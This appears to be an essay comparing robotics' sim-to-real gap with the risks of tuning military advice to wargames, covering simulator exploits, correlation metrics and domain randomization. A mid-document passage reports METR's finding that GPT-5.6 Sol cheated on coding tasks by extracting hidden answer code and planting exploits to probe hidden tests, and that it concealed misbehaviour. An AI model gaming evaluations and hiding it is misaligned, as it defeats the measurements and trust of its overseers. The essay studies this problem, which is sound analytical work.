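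Simulated surroundings are also simpler than real ones. Rooms are tidier, terrain is smoother, and people usually follow fixed paths and react in a few simple ways. If simulated people always step aside, a delivery robot can learn to keep driving, and it will then drive at a real pedestrian who is looking at a phone.

### Parameter error and structural error

The polished floor is an example of parameter error, a wrong value for a quantity in the simulator. Setting the friction to 0.4 would correct it. A structural error is a missing or incorrectly modeled mechanism, which no choice of parameter values can fix. The robotic fish's fluid model had a structural error because its formula left out vortices. Aljalbout and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they list "parameterization" separately from "modeling" among the sources of the gap.

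Parameter errors and structural errors can be hard to tell apart in practice. Imagine a simulator that gives a motor a constant maximum torque, while the real motor delivers 10 newton-metres on a full battery and 7 on a nearly empty one. No constant is right for both charge levels. Engineers who measure only with a full battery will find that 10 fits perfectly, and those who measure only with a nearly empty one will think they have a parameter error and change the value to 7. They will find the structural error only when they compare measurements from both conditions.

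### How small errors add up

A simulator that is nearly right at every step can still be far off by the end of a run. The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024) derive for a run of $H$ steps in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1 and is the same in the simulator as in reality. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. For example, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means that no event's probability is off by more than one percentage point.

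Now start the same policy in the simulator and in reality, and pair the two runs so that they stay together as often as the probabilities allow. At each step they separate with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. After $t$ steps they have separated with a probability of at most $t\varepsilon$, so the expected rewards at that point differ by at most $t\varepsilon$. Adding up the differences gives

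$$|J_{sim}(\pi) - J_{real}(\pi)| \le \varepsilon\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (H-1)) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the value over ten steps can be wrong by up to 0.45 out of a possible 10. Over a hundred steps the error can reach 49.5 out of 100, which is 110 times as large. At 201 steps this bound on the error equals the highest possible total reward, so it no longer rules out any possible error.

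This is a worst case, and a loose one for long runs, because the sum treats a run that has already gone astray as if it could go astray again. Lobel and Parr avoid this double counting and get a lower limit,

$$H - \frac{1 - (1-\varepsilon)^H}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 0.44 for ten steps and 36.6 for a hundred. A simple case, adapted from theirs, reaches it. Suppose that a simulated robot never falls and earns one point per step, while the real robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up. Over a hundred steps the simulated robot earns 100 points and the real one averages 63.4.

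The policy that scores best in the simulator can perform worse on hardware than the best policy there by up to twice the limit on the simulator's error, because the simulator may underrate the better policy by the full limit and overrate the chosen one by the same amount.

Most robots lose less than this because they observe their mistakes. A robot that drifts left can steer back, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But the limit assumes that $\varepsilon$ holds in every state the policy reaches, while engineers usually measure average error on recorded runs. A newly trained policy may reach states outside those recordings, as the policies trained for ANYmal D did.

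### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of the gap is the drop in success rate from simulation to hardware. If a policy stacks blocks in 90% of simulated trials and 60% of real ones, the drop is 30 percentage points. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that you can't tell from this number where or why the transfer failed, and that two policies with the same success rate can differ greatly in robustness. Engineers can also record the commands from a real run, replay them in the simulator, and measure how far the simulated path departs from the real one. This takes no extra robot time, but it tests the simulator only on the recorded motions.

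To find out whether a simulator can identify the better of two policies, engineers need to test several policies on both sides. Let $x_i$ be the simulated score of policy $i$ and $y_i$ its real score, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. The usual summary is the Pearson correlation:

$$\frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

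Pearson correlation is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and close to 0 if there is no linear relation. The two scores don't have to be equal, so a simulator that scores every policy 20 points below its real score still has a correlation of 1. Spearman correlation uses the same formula on the policies' ranks instead of their scores.

Neither correlation shows how much real performance would be lost by choosing the wrong policy. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore also reports the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure finds the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 78% and 40%. If the simulator swaps the first two, the violation is 1.3 percentage points,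 and if it swaps the last two, the violation is 25.3 points. The Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues used correlation to test a simulator, Habitat, by asking whether agents that did better in it also did better on a robot. Researchers had held a public navigation contest in Habitat in 2019. In the navigation task, an agent has to reach a point in an unfamiliar room using only its camera and the point's distance and direction.

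The group trained nine agents by reinforcement learning, each for 500 million steps. The agents differed in what they saw (colour images, depth measurements, or depth estimated from colour images) and in the settings of the training simulator. The group then arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5-by-10-metre lab room in three layouts and scanned each layout to make a simulated copy. Each agent ran each of five trips per layout three times in the simulated copy and three times in the real room on LoCoBot. This made 810 trips in total, and the 405 real ones took 40.5 hours.

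Kadian and colleagues measured the success rate and a score called SPL, which gives full credit only to a successful trip along the shortest path. Under the contest's settings, all but one of the agents succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, but their real-world success rates varied widely.

Collisions explained much of the mismatch. When a simulated agent hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the wall instead of stopping. It then measured the distance travelled as a straight line between the agent's positions before and after the step, even where that line passed through the wall. Agents learned to exploit this to cut corners, and some of their paths measured shorter than the shortest possible path. On the real robot, bump sensors force a stop on contact. Several other simulators also let agents slide, because it makes control smoother for human players. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation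 for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), a follow-up project, turned sliding off from the start.

Kadian and colleagues next ran the same agents in 22 versions of the test simulator, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the agents' movements. The best version had no sliding and no movement error. The contest had no movement error either, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding.

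| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in a different order on the robot | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

Kadian and colleagues chose the best version by its correlation on the same nine agents for which they report the result. The new figures are therefore probably somewhat too high, because the top score in a search usually owes something to chance. With 22 candidates and a clear physical reason for the winning change, the exaggeration is unlikely to be large. It is more surprising that the best setting for movement error was zero, since the formula for that error came from measurements of real robots, yet every amount of it made the predictions worse. The group suspects that the formula doesn't match conditions on their robot.

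The problem looks milder in the individual agents' scores than in the low correlation. The three agents trained with sliding on averaged an SPL of 0.77 under the contest's settings and 0.61 on the robot, a drop of 0.16. The six trained without sliding dropped half as much, from 0.63 to 0.55. (The two groups also differed in the movement error they trained with, so sliding may not explain all of the difference.) The three still did slightly better on the robot, on average, than the other six, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies which rely on sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". The agent that did best on the robot also had the highest SPL in the contest simulator, but it led by only 0.81 to 0.80, compared with 0.70 to 0.64 with sliding off.

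### Right order, wrong scores

Much of the recent work tests vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Nishizawa and colleagues built simulated copies of three robot workplaces and compared two such policies on each of three tasks. They ran every policy 20 times on the robot and 80 times in simulation. In eight of nine comparisons, the policy that did better in simulation also did better on the robot, but the simulated success rates differed from the robot's by an average of 31.4 percentage points.

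In the ninth comparison, the two policies succeeded in 40% and 35% of real trials, while the simulator gave them success rates of 37.5% and 73.75%. Each policy had 20 real trials, so they differed by only one success, eight against seven, and chance may have decided which counted as better. *AnyRank* (2026) warns of this problem for closely matched policies. Chance is much less likely to explain why the simulator's score for the second policy was almost 39 points too high.

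Errors that are similar for all policies have little effect on how they rank. *DREAM* (2026) reports simulated success rates 7 to 14 points below the real ones in almost every case, but the simulation preserved the comparison between policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model as the simulator to test eight versions of a policy in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Its predictions were also too low, but they correlated with the real results. Such scores could be used to choose among these policies, but deciding whether the best one is good enough to use requires accurate scores.

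Some learned simulators now also come close to real success rates. The predicted rates in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) differ from the real ones by an average of 2.41 points. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared its simulated results for eight policies with a public leaderboard of real trials and found correlations of 0.989 (Pearson) and 0.970 (Spearman).

In all these cases the developers tested their own simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) instead compared three existing simulators, using five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The average Spearman correlations were much lower, at 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. With only five policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.1. Even so, the results suggest that near-perfect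 correlations are not yet typical of publicly available simulators.

The averages also hide large differences between conditions. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its correlation was zero when they changed the lighting or blurred the image. Accuracy varies by task too, so good results on one task don't show that a simulator is reliable on another. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), the established simulator IsaacLab had a Pearson correlation of 0.649 for pushing a block and 0.237 for threading a rope.

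### Why optimization can break a ranking

Even without any optimization, a high correlation can mislead someone choosing among good policies, because policies are easier to rank correctly when they range from poor to excellent than when all of them are good. *PrimeSim* (2026) includes an example, though with another simulator in place of a real robot. A learned simulator that served as a reference had a correlation of 0.91 across eight policies. The three strongest succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time, but it estimated 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which puts the best policy below the other two.

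Optimizing policies inside the simulator adds a different problem. Ranking policies by simulated score is sound if the simulator's error, the $E$ in $S = V + E$, is about the same for every policy. This can hold for ordinary policies that engineers trained elsewhere, because nothing in their training favoured a large $E$. Training inside the simulator favours a large $E$ and raises it by different amounts for different policies, which can make the ranking wrong.

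In a hypothetical example, three ordinary policies have real success rates of 40%, 55% and 70%, and a simulator scores them at 30%, 45% and 60%. The correlation is 1. A fourth policy, which training has tuned to a flaw in the simulator, scores 90% in simulation and 35% in reality. Because it ranks first in simulation and last in reality, including it lowers the correlation to about −0.19, even though the simulator has not changed. The earlier correlation was correct, but only for the kind of policy that engineers had tested.

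Most of the policies in the recent comparisons were not trained to score highly in the simulator later used to evaluate them. Those that Nishizawa and colleagues tested, for instance, learned from human demonstrations. Kadian's agents did train in Habitat itself, and scores there were most inflated for the three that had trained with sliding on. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controllers are the extreme case of this inflation.

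Even mild adaptation to a simulator can change how well its scores predict real performance. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* also reports fine-tuning the five policies on demonstrations recorded in REALM. A little fine-tuning helped the policies cope with the simulator's unfamiliar images, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the ranking was still reasonable, but the simulator was worse than before any fine-tuning at predicting which disturbances hurt a policy most. The researchers blame overfitting to the simulated tasks. These policies only imitated demonstrations, so a search that directly rewards high simulated scores could well make the simulator's predictions even less reliable.

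Engineers who optimize policies in a simulator therefore have to measure its correlation with real-world results again, using the optimized policies. This requires more trials on the robot, and each trip took about six minutes in Kadian's lab.

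## Whether advice tuned to wargames fails in the same way

Engineers who distrust a policy can put it on the robot and watch what happens. A staff that distrusts its advice has no such test short of a war, so the claim that wargame-tuned advice fails as robot policies do has to rest largely on an argument by analogy. It has five premises:

1. The wargame misrepresents war in some respects.
2. The search behind the advice is strong enough to find those errors.
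3. The errors help some strategies more than others.
4. In the real conflict, the winning strategy loses the advantage it got from them.
5. Nobody notices before the commander acts on the advice.

If all five premises hold, tuning steers the commander towards a plan that wins because of the game's errors and does worse in the war. The argument fails if any one of them is false. For example, if an error helps every plan equally, the best plan still ranks first.

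### The Army's simulated commanders

The closest thing to a test comes from a U.S. Army Research Laboratory project, begun in fiscal year 2020, on AI for command and control (directing forces). Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), in *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, describe the aim as producing plans at least as good as an expert planner's. Their test scenario, Tiger Claw, is a hypothetical attack written by military experts at Fort Benning, Georgia. A Blue task force with tanks, artillery and helicopters must cross a wadi (a dry river bed), destroy the Red force and seize ground on the far side.

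Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues built this scenario twice in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021). One version ran in StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction strategy game. They drew a new map on which units could cross the wadi at only a few points, put military symbols on the game's units and changed the units' speed, range, damage and health. Blue earned 10 points for crossing the wadi and 10 for destroying a Red unit, and lost 10 for retreating or losing one of its own units. After 8,000 practice battles against the game's built-in opponent, the trained commander scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units. The human played only ten battles, so the comparison is weak.

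The other version ran in OpSim, a military simulator that helps staffs compare plans. The reward gave one point for a destroyed Red unit and half a point for a damaged one. It deducted the same amounts for Blue's losses, and a small amount at every step for distance from the goal. Training took 212,000 simulated battles, run in 44 hours on 39 parallel processes. Goecks and colleagues then ran 100 test battles to compare the trained commander with one that followed rules military experts had written from Army doctrine.

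| Average units lost per battle | Rule-based commander | Trained commander |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | about 4 | 0.4 |
| Red | 5.4 | 8.4 |

Red lost about 1.4 units for each Blue unit lost under the rule-based commander, and 21 for each under the trained one. The trained commander fought only with its armoured and fighting-infantry companies and kept its vulnerable units out of the battle, which looks sensible. With 100 test battles, luck can't explain much of the difference. But the training and the test battles both ran in OpSim, so any fault in the simulator would have affected both.

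Goecks and colleagues found such a fault. In early experiments, an agent learned to send armoured vehicles across impassable terrain because the simulator allowed it. The researchers don't say which of the two simulators had the fault, and nothing in the paper suggests that the results above depend on it. They warn that this kind of exploitation often goes unnoticed during training and is found only when someone carefully examines the agent's learned behaviour.

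Two later papers from the laboratory also report exploitation of the simulator during training. *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control* (Park, Vindiola and colleagues, 2022) reports that training helped strengthen the wargame engine "by discovering and exploiting weaknesses in its design". *Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022) describes a Blue commander trained in OpSim for two weeks, over about a million battles, against a Red plan written by a person. After 30,000 battles it had learned to lead with Apache helicopters, and after 420,000 to call in artillery. By 950,000 it was sending an armoured company by a northern route to avoid detection and attack Red's artillery early. In ten test battles it destroyed the whole Red force while most of Blue's stayed fully capable. The paper also says that exploitation during training helped locate unexpected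 behaviour in the simulator, but doesn't describe that behaviour.

The three reports of exploitation come from overlapping teams, so they may partly concern the same faults. They are still good evidence that a search for high scores can exploit errors in a military simulation. They don't show that plans that exploit these errors fail in the field, because all the tests took place in simulators.

### Errors that help some plans more than others

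Every wargame simplifies, and its simplifications can favour particular plans, as in the StarCraft version of Tiger Claw. Goecks and colleagues took weapon ranges from open sources and speeds from the scenario's orders, but they had to estimate damage and health, and they chose values that would make the battle challenging for both sides. They also gave most units a single weapon, whereas a real company has several. These choices are reasonable for a training problem, but they make the relative strength of tanks and infantry depend partly on what makes a balanced game. They therefore help or hurt a plan that sends tanks against infantry far more than one that keeps the two apart.

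An error in a wargame favors some plans over others whenever the plans differ in how much they rely on what the game gets wrong. A game that leaves out fuel makes long advances look better than they are, and one that leaves out domestic opinion does the same for long wars. It is hard to think of a realistic error that would help every plan equally.

Constant rules make errors easier to exploit. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a RAND study for the U.S. Air Force, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) compared ten games and test environments common in AI research with ten military planning and control tasks. They rated each from 0 to 4 on ten features that make a problem hard, such as noise, incomplete information and how fast circumstances change. For the games, 30% of the ratings were above zero, compared with 93% for the military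 tasks. Every game received a zero for speed of change, and no military task did. They conclude that game-playing programs reach superhuman performance by exploiting constant rules, and that "nature and the adversary" break that constancy in military tasks.

The ratings are expert judgements, and the games include tic-tac-toe and Tetris, which are very different from professional wargames. A combat simulation has far more of the hard features, but once programmers have written its rules, they stay as constant during training as the rules of chess.

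Showing that the advantage disappears in a real conflict is harder, because a surprising plan may be a real discovery. Park and colleagues compare what their system could offer with move 37, an unconventional move by the Go program AlphaGo. Go has the same rules in training and in a match, so a strange move that wins in training is just as good in a match. But success in OpSim doesn't guarantee that the northern route would work in a real conflict. Real Red sensors might also miss a company there, or the route may work only because OpSim models detection too simply, and the score would be the same in both cases.

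Some of the commander's advantages in OpSim clearly wouldn't carry over to war. Park and colleagues point out that their commander has complete knowledge of every Blue unit throughout the operation, while a real headquarters depends on radios and sensors that may fail. The training battles also kept the terrain and each side's equipment almost unchanged. In war, bad weather can slow vehicles, and estimates of the enemy's strength will be imperfect. It is fairly safe to infer from the simulator's stated limits that a plan that depends on precise timing between units could do well in OpSim but fail in war when one message arrives late.

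### How strong the search has to be

The number of battles gives a rough idea of how likely a search is to find an error. Suppose only one plan in 100,000 uses a particular flaw. Training in OpSim took 212,000 battles, and if each had tested a random plan, the probability that at least one plan used the flaw would be about 88%. For a staff that tries three plans, the probability is 0.003%. Training isn't a random search, so the 88% figure only indicates scale.

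Even this rough guide is unreliable for language models, because a model that can read and reason about its task may find a flaw without many attempts. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, met this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

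METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

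| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

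These were software tasks, not wargames, and METR believes that prompts and the wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats. A model acting as a military adviser might be less inclined to cheat, or have less opportunity. But if it could read the adjudication program or the umpire's instructions, it could plausibly find a winning loophole in its first game. The number of games played would then be a poor measure of how hard the adviser had searched.

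METR could calculate three estimates because it knew which solutions its tasks were supposed to allow. A staff that gets a 90% win rate from a combat simulation can't correct that rate in the same way until someone identifies which wins depend on a fault in the simulation.

### What reviewers would miss

Anyone who looks at the map can easily spot tanks driving across impassable ground. Goecks and colleagues found visualization tools essential for discovering unintended behaviour and wanted better ones. But if an attack succeeds because the simulated Red artillery takes two minutes too long to respond, it looks like any other well-timed attack on the map. A reviewer would have to know how fast real artillery responds to see the problem.

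Reviewers may also be less critical of a computer than of a person. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) of the U.S. Naval War College argue that people can debate a human adjudicator's ruling but often accept a model's without question, a habit known as automation bias. They write from professional experience and don't measure how often this happens.

Asking the adviser to explain itself might not help much either. METR notes that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour as well as to cheat. It also found this behaviour fairly overt and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported it. Reviewers will therefore probably catch crude exploits but miss at least some that look like ordinary good planning.

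### Objections from the practice of wargaming

Compton and colleagues would object that anyone who tunes advice to a wargame misunderstands what wargames are for. They describe wargames as exercises that produce qualitative insights about decisions under stress, and insist that they're "not predictive models". In their view, a wargame is useful because it shows how commanders respond when a carrier sinks, or what an adversary does when a plan fails. If a game is run for the discussion and nobody takes the score seriously, a player gains nothing by exploiting the score.

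This is a good defence of discussion games but not of exercise-tuned advice. A staff that ranks plans by their wargame results is treating those results as predictions, whatever the game's designers intended. OpSim connects directly to the Army's command software and shows planners a matrix of how Blue and Red plans did against each other. Park and colleagues write that an AI adviser would give commanders strategies "proven successful in simulated exploration". Compton and colleagues themselves worry about this use of models, though in their example people would be the ones exploiting the model. They warn that players who face an algorithm may try to "beat the machine" and that the lessons could lead to unjustified changes in war plans.

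A stronger objection to the analogy is that people who play a game once barely optimize against it. GE 26 produced only about six moves in two weeks, too few for any learning algorithm to get far. A staff with three plans might pick the wrong one through bad luck, but it is very unlikely to have found a rare flaw in the rules. The comparison with trained robot policies is therefore weak for advice from a single exercise among people.

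Repeated exercises are a less clear case. If a navy plays the same campaign under the same rules for twenty years, promotes the officers who win and keeps the ideas that did well, the games become a slow search for whatever wins under those rules. But repetition doesn't have to produce strategies that exploit the rules. The Naval War College played out a war with Japan many times between the world wars, and Compton and colleagues quote Admiral Chester Nimitz as saying that nothing in the actual war came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. Nimitz credited the many people who had played and the many different ways they had played, and keeping only what scores best would tend to remove that variety.

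Human umpires provide another defence against exploits that physics engines lack. A physics engine applies its rules to a twitching virtual creature even when the result is absurd, but an umpire who sees tanks crossing impassable ground can disallow the move. A sensible person watching a simulator would reject many of the best-known exploits in the same way. Compton and colleagues value human adjudication because players can question a ruling and the umpire can change it.

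But umpires can only disallow what they recognize as wrong. An umpire who believes that an enemy would surrender after losing its capital will approve plans based on that belief, and players who know the umpire thinks this will write such plans. Overruling moves during a search also changes what the search finds. When engineers limited the motor speed of the robotic fish, its policy produced the same false thrust with smaller, faster strokes. If planners rerun a program's search each time it produces an absurd plan, they may end up with a plan whose error the umpire can't see.

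Umpires can't follow large-scale training. Spending one minute on each of the 212,000 battles in OpSim would take about 3,500 hours. They could review the finished plan, but by then the search has settled on it, and they can no longer see which rulings led to the plan.

A more basic objection is that the main errors in wargames concern people, while the famous robotics cases concern physics. The outcome of a war depends on whether soldiers keep fighting, allies honour their commitments and governments accept losses. On this view, strategists who get these wrong lack knowledge. They aren't exploiting a bug the way Sims's creatures exploited rounding errors, so they can learn little from robotics.

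Training can exploit a simulation's errors about people as well as its errors in physics. If a simulated Red commander always follows the same plan, Blue learns to count on that plan and attack wherever it is weak, just as a delivery robot can learn to count on simulated pedestrians who always step aside. Park and colleagues trained their Blue commander against a fixed plan of this kind. Walsh and colleagues judge that models of adversary behaviour are less mature than models based on physics, so errors about people may give a search more to exploit.

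The objection is stronger when applied to remedies. Engineers can measure a floor's friction before the robot walks on it, but nobody can measure in advance how long a government will accept casualties. The one surprise Nimitz mentioned was a tactic the enemy chose, which better tables of hit probabilities wouldn't have predicted.

### Opponents who respond to the advice

An enemy may change its plans because of what Blue has decided to do, whereas a floor doesn't become more slippery because a robot has learned to walk on it. Advice tuned to a wargame can therefore fail even if the wargame contained no error when the staff played it.

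Suppose Blue can attack by a northern or a southern route, and Red has enough troops to guard only one. Blue's chances of success are as follows.

| | Red guards the north | Red guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| Blue attacks in the north | 30% | 90% |
| Blue attacks in the south | 90% | 30% |

Intelligence correctly reports that Red plans to guard the south. The wargame uses that plan, so any competent search recommends the northern route and predicts a 90% chance of success. If Red learns of the recommendation, or works out that Blue will reason this way, it moves its troops north and Blue's chance falls to 30%. Choosing the route by a coin toss would give Blue a 60% chance wherever Red puts its troops.

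In general, let $J(a, r)$ be the result when Blue follows plan $a$ and Red follows plan $r$. Tuning against a fixed Red plan $r_0$ looks for

$$\max_a J(a, r_0).$$

If Red can observe Blue's choice and respond, Blue should instead look for

$$\max_a \min_r J(a, r),$$

where $a$ can include choosing at random, as long as Red sees only the odds and not the outcome of the toss. The plan that does best by the first measure can do badly by the second, because it may owe its high score entirely to $r_0$.

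Park and colleagues saw this kind of adaptation in OpSim. When they let both sides learn, each side's policy kept changing in response to the other's. That complicated the analysis, so they reported results against the fixed Red plan. They also suggest using what Blue learned to strengthen Red's plan, an improvement a real opponent could also make.

Economists know a related problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976. A common textbook example concerns unemployment $u$ and inflation $\pi$:

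$$u = u^* - b(\pi - \pi^e),$$

where $u^*$ is the normal rate of unemployment, $\pi^e$ is the inflation that people expect and $b$ is a positive number. As long as people expect stable prices, the data show lower unemployment in years of higher inflation. A government might conclude that it can permanently lower unemployment by permanently raising inflation. But people come to expect the higher inflation, $\pi^e$ catches up with $\pi$, and unemployment returns to $u^*$. The pattern in the data was real, but it depended on expectations that the new policy changed.

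A model of an adversary's behaviour can stop working for the same reason. Suppose Red has backed down in every past crisis in which Blue moved ships close to its coast. A wargame based on that record will favour moving ships. If Blue makes this a standing policy, Red may buy missiles that make the ships vulnerable, and the record would then no longer predict what Red will do.

The parallel is imperfect because the public can usually see economic policy, while armies hide their plans. Red can't adapt to an attack it doesn't expect, but it has much more opportunity to adapt to an alliance, a public threat or a fleet that takes ten years to build. Adaptation is therefore probably a larger problem for strategic advice than for advice about a single engagement, although the published training experiments mostly concern engagements.

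Playing against a learning opponent, as Wang and Soatto did in MiniHedgemony, makes advice less dependent on one fixed plan. But the opponent still pursues the goals rewarded by the game's scoring and learns under its rules. A real adversary may want something else, or use a method the rules leave out.

### One war and one chosen plan

Roboticists can measure the reality gap because they can repeat trials. Kadian and colleagues needed 405 real trips to compare nine navigation agents. By conventional statistical standards, a staff would need results from nearly fifty comparable wars to distinguish a plan that works 70% of the time from one that works half the time. Wars are rare and differ in their weapons, terrain and governments, so no such sample exists.

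A single war can still expose a large error. If a plan fails after a wargame put its chance of success at 90%, that failure is seven times as likely if the true chance of success was 30% as it is if the prediction was right. But the commander gets this evidence only after following the advice, and the next war may be too different for the correction to apply.

A commander who chooses one of three plans also sees the result of only that plan, whereas Kadian and colleagues ran all nine agents in the real room. So even a long series of wars wouldn't show directly whether the wargame had ranked each set of plans correctly.

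Sometimes even the effect of the chosen plan is unclear. If a government follows advice to reinforce an island and no attack comes, the reinforcements may have deterred the enemy, or the enemy may never have intended to attack.

The missing results can also make an adviser look better than it is. Suppose a source produces 100 recommendations over many years. Eighty are sound and succeed 70% of the time, while twenty exploit errors in a wargame and succeed 20% of the time. Commanders recognize fifteen of the bad ones and reject them. The 85 that they follow succeed about 67% of the time, and the fifteen rejected plans don't affect that figure because they were never carried out. If later commanders rely on this record and accept everything from the same source, the success rate will fall to 60%.

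## Domain randomization and testing advice across many wargame variants

A military staff can replay a wargame under different rules, though it can't rehearse the war itself. If a plan wins under only one set of rules, the replays may expose that weakness before a commander relies on the plan. Domain randomization applies the same idea to robots by varying properties such as friction and mass in simulation, so a robot gains little from relying on one exact value.

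### The method step by step

In *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), Mehta, Diaz and colleagues write out the standard procedure, which comes down to five steps:

1. Choose the parameters to vary, and a lowest and a highest value for each.
2. At the start of a practice run, draw a value for every parameter, with all values in its range equally likely.
3. Build the simulator with those values and run the policy in it.
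4. Adjust the policy so that actions that earned more reward become more likely.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat until training ends.

Over many runs, this pushes the policy towards the highest average reward across the ranges, $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[J(\theta, \xi)]$ in the notation used for the catapult. The ranges determine which simulators are included in the average.

The robot that learned to walk on a simulated floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8 slipped on a real one with 0.4. If its engineers draw the coefficient at random between 0.3 and 0.9 for each practice run, one run in six takes place on a floor at least as slippery as the real one. A gait that needs good grip falls in those runs, so training favours shorter, more careful steps. The engineers need only a range that contains the real coefficient, not its exact value.

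The method also works against exploits. In an earlier example, a plan worth 20 scored 100 because the wargame left out fuel. If only one version in ten leaves out fuel and the others score the plan correctly, its average is $0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 20 = 28$, and any plan worth 50 that doesn't exploit the omission beats it.

### From noisy sensors to a robot hand

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey of the University of Sussex tested an early form of the idea. They simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, and evolved small neural networks to steer it around obstacles or towards a lamp. They ran the simulation with no random noise in the sensors and motors, with as much as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice as much. After five evolutionary runs for each task and noise level, they loaded the networks onto the real robot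 and judged by eye how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The match was very good for networks evolved with the measured level of noise.

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed that a designer should model only the few interactions that the robot's behaviour needs, which he called the base set, and randomly vary everything else the program needs to run from trial to trial. Suppose the designer knows that a sensor pointed in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13, but not how the values are distributed. If the simulator always returns 7, the controller may come to depend on that value. If the way of picking the value changes in every trial, the controller can depend only on the value being between 0 and 13.

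Controllers also have to tolerate small errors in the base set. Jakobi hypothesized that if they meet both conditions, it doesn't matter how inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. He built two crude simulations on this principle. One produced controllers for a simple memory task on the Khepera, and the other for a robot that told a triangle from a square and steered towards the triangle. Both sets of controllers worked robustly on the hardware. But a designer has to notice an assumption before randomizing it, and Jakobi found that identifying the filler was the hardest part, because most of it enters as a by-product of modelling.

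OpenAI made the method famous with *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), which trained a policy in simulation to turn a block in a robot hand until the block matched a target orientation. The training varied friction, masses, sizes, motor strength and the look of the scene. On the physical hand, the policy reached a median of 13 targets in a row, while a policy trained without any randomization reached a median of zero. Each policy had only ten trials, but so large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

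For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI automated the choice of randomization ranges. Training started with a single simulator, and a program widened each range whenever the policy did well at its edge. The hand solved the cube in 60% of trials when the scramble took 15 face turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26, the hardest case. A conventional program chose which faces to turn, and the learned policy controlled the hand.

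### Gains and costs on today's robots

Aljalbout and colleagues count domain randomization among the most popular ways of coping with the reality gap, and cite four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing as successes. *GzDRL* (2026) measured the gain on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that had to balance a pendulum, varying mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% in either direction. In 1,000 test runs with varied dynamics, a policy trained on such variations earned an average reward of 643, against 440 for one trained on fixed values. The test runs were also simulated, so they measure tolerance of these variations, not how well either policy would fly a real quadrotor.

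The benefit of domain randomization depends largely on what engineers vary. For robot arms controlled by vision-language-action policies, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that changing the camera's position and the table's height raised success more than changing the background, lighting or clutter. Changing all five worked best. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports no clear benefit from randomizing a small bicycle robot's actuator gains, which set how strongly the motors respond to an error. It recommends randomizing few parameters over wide ranges, mainly because such a set is easier to tune.

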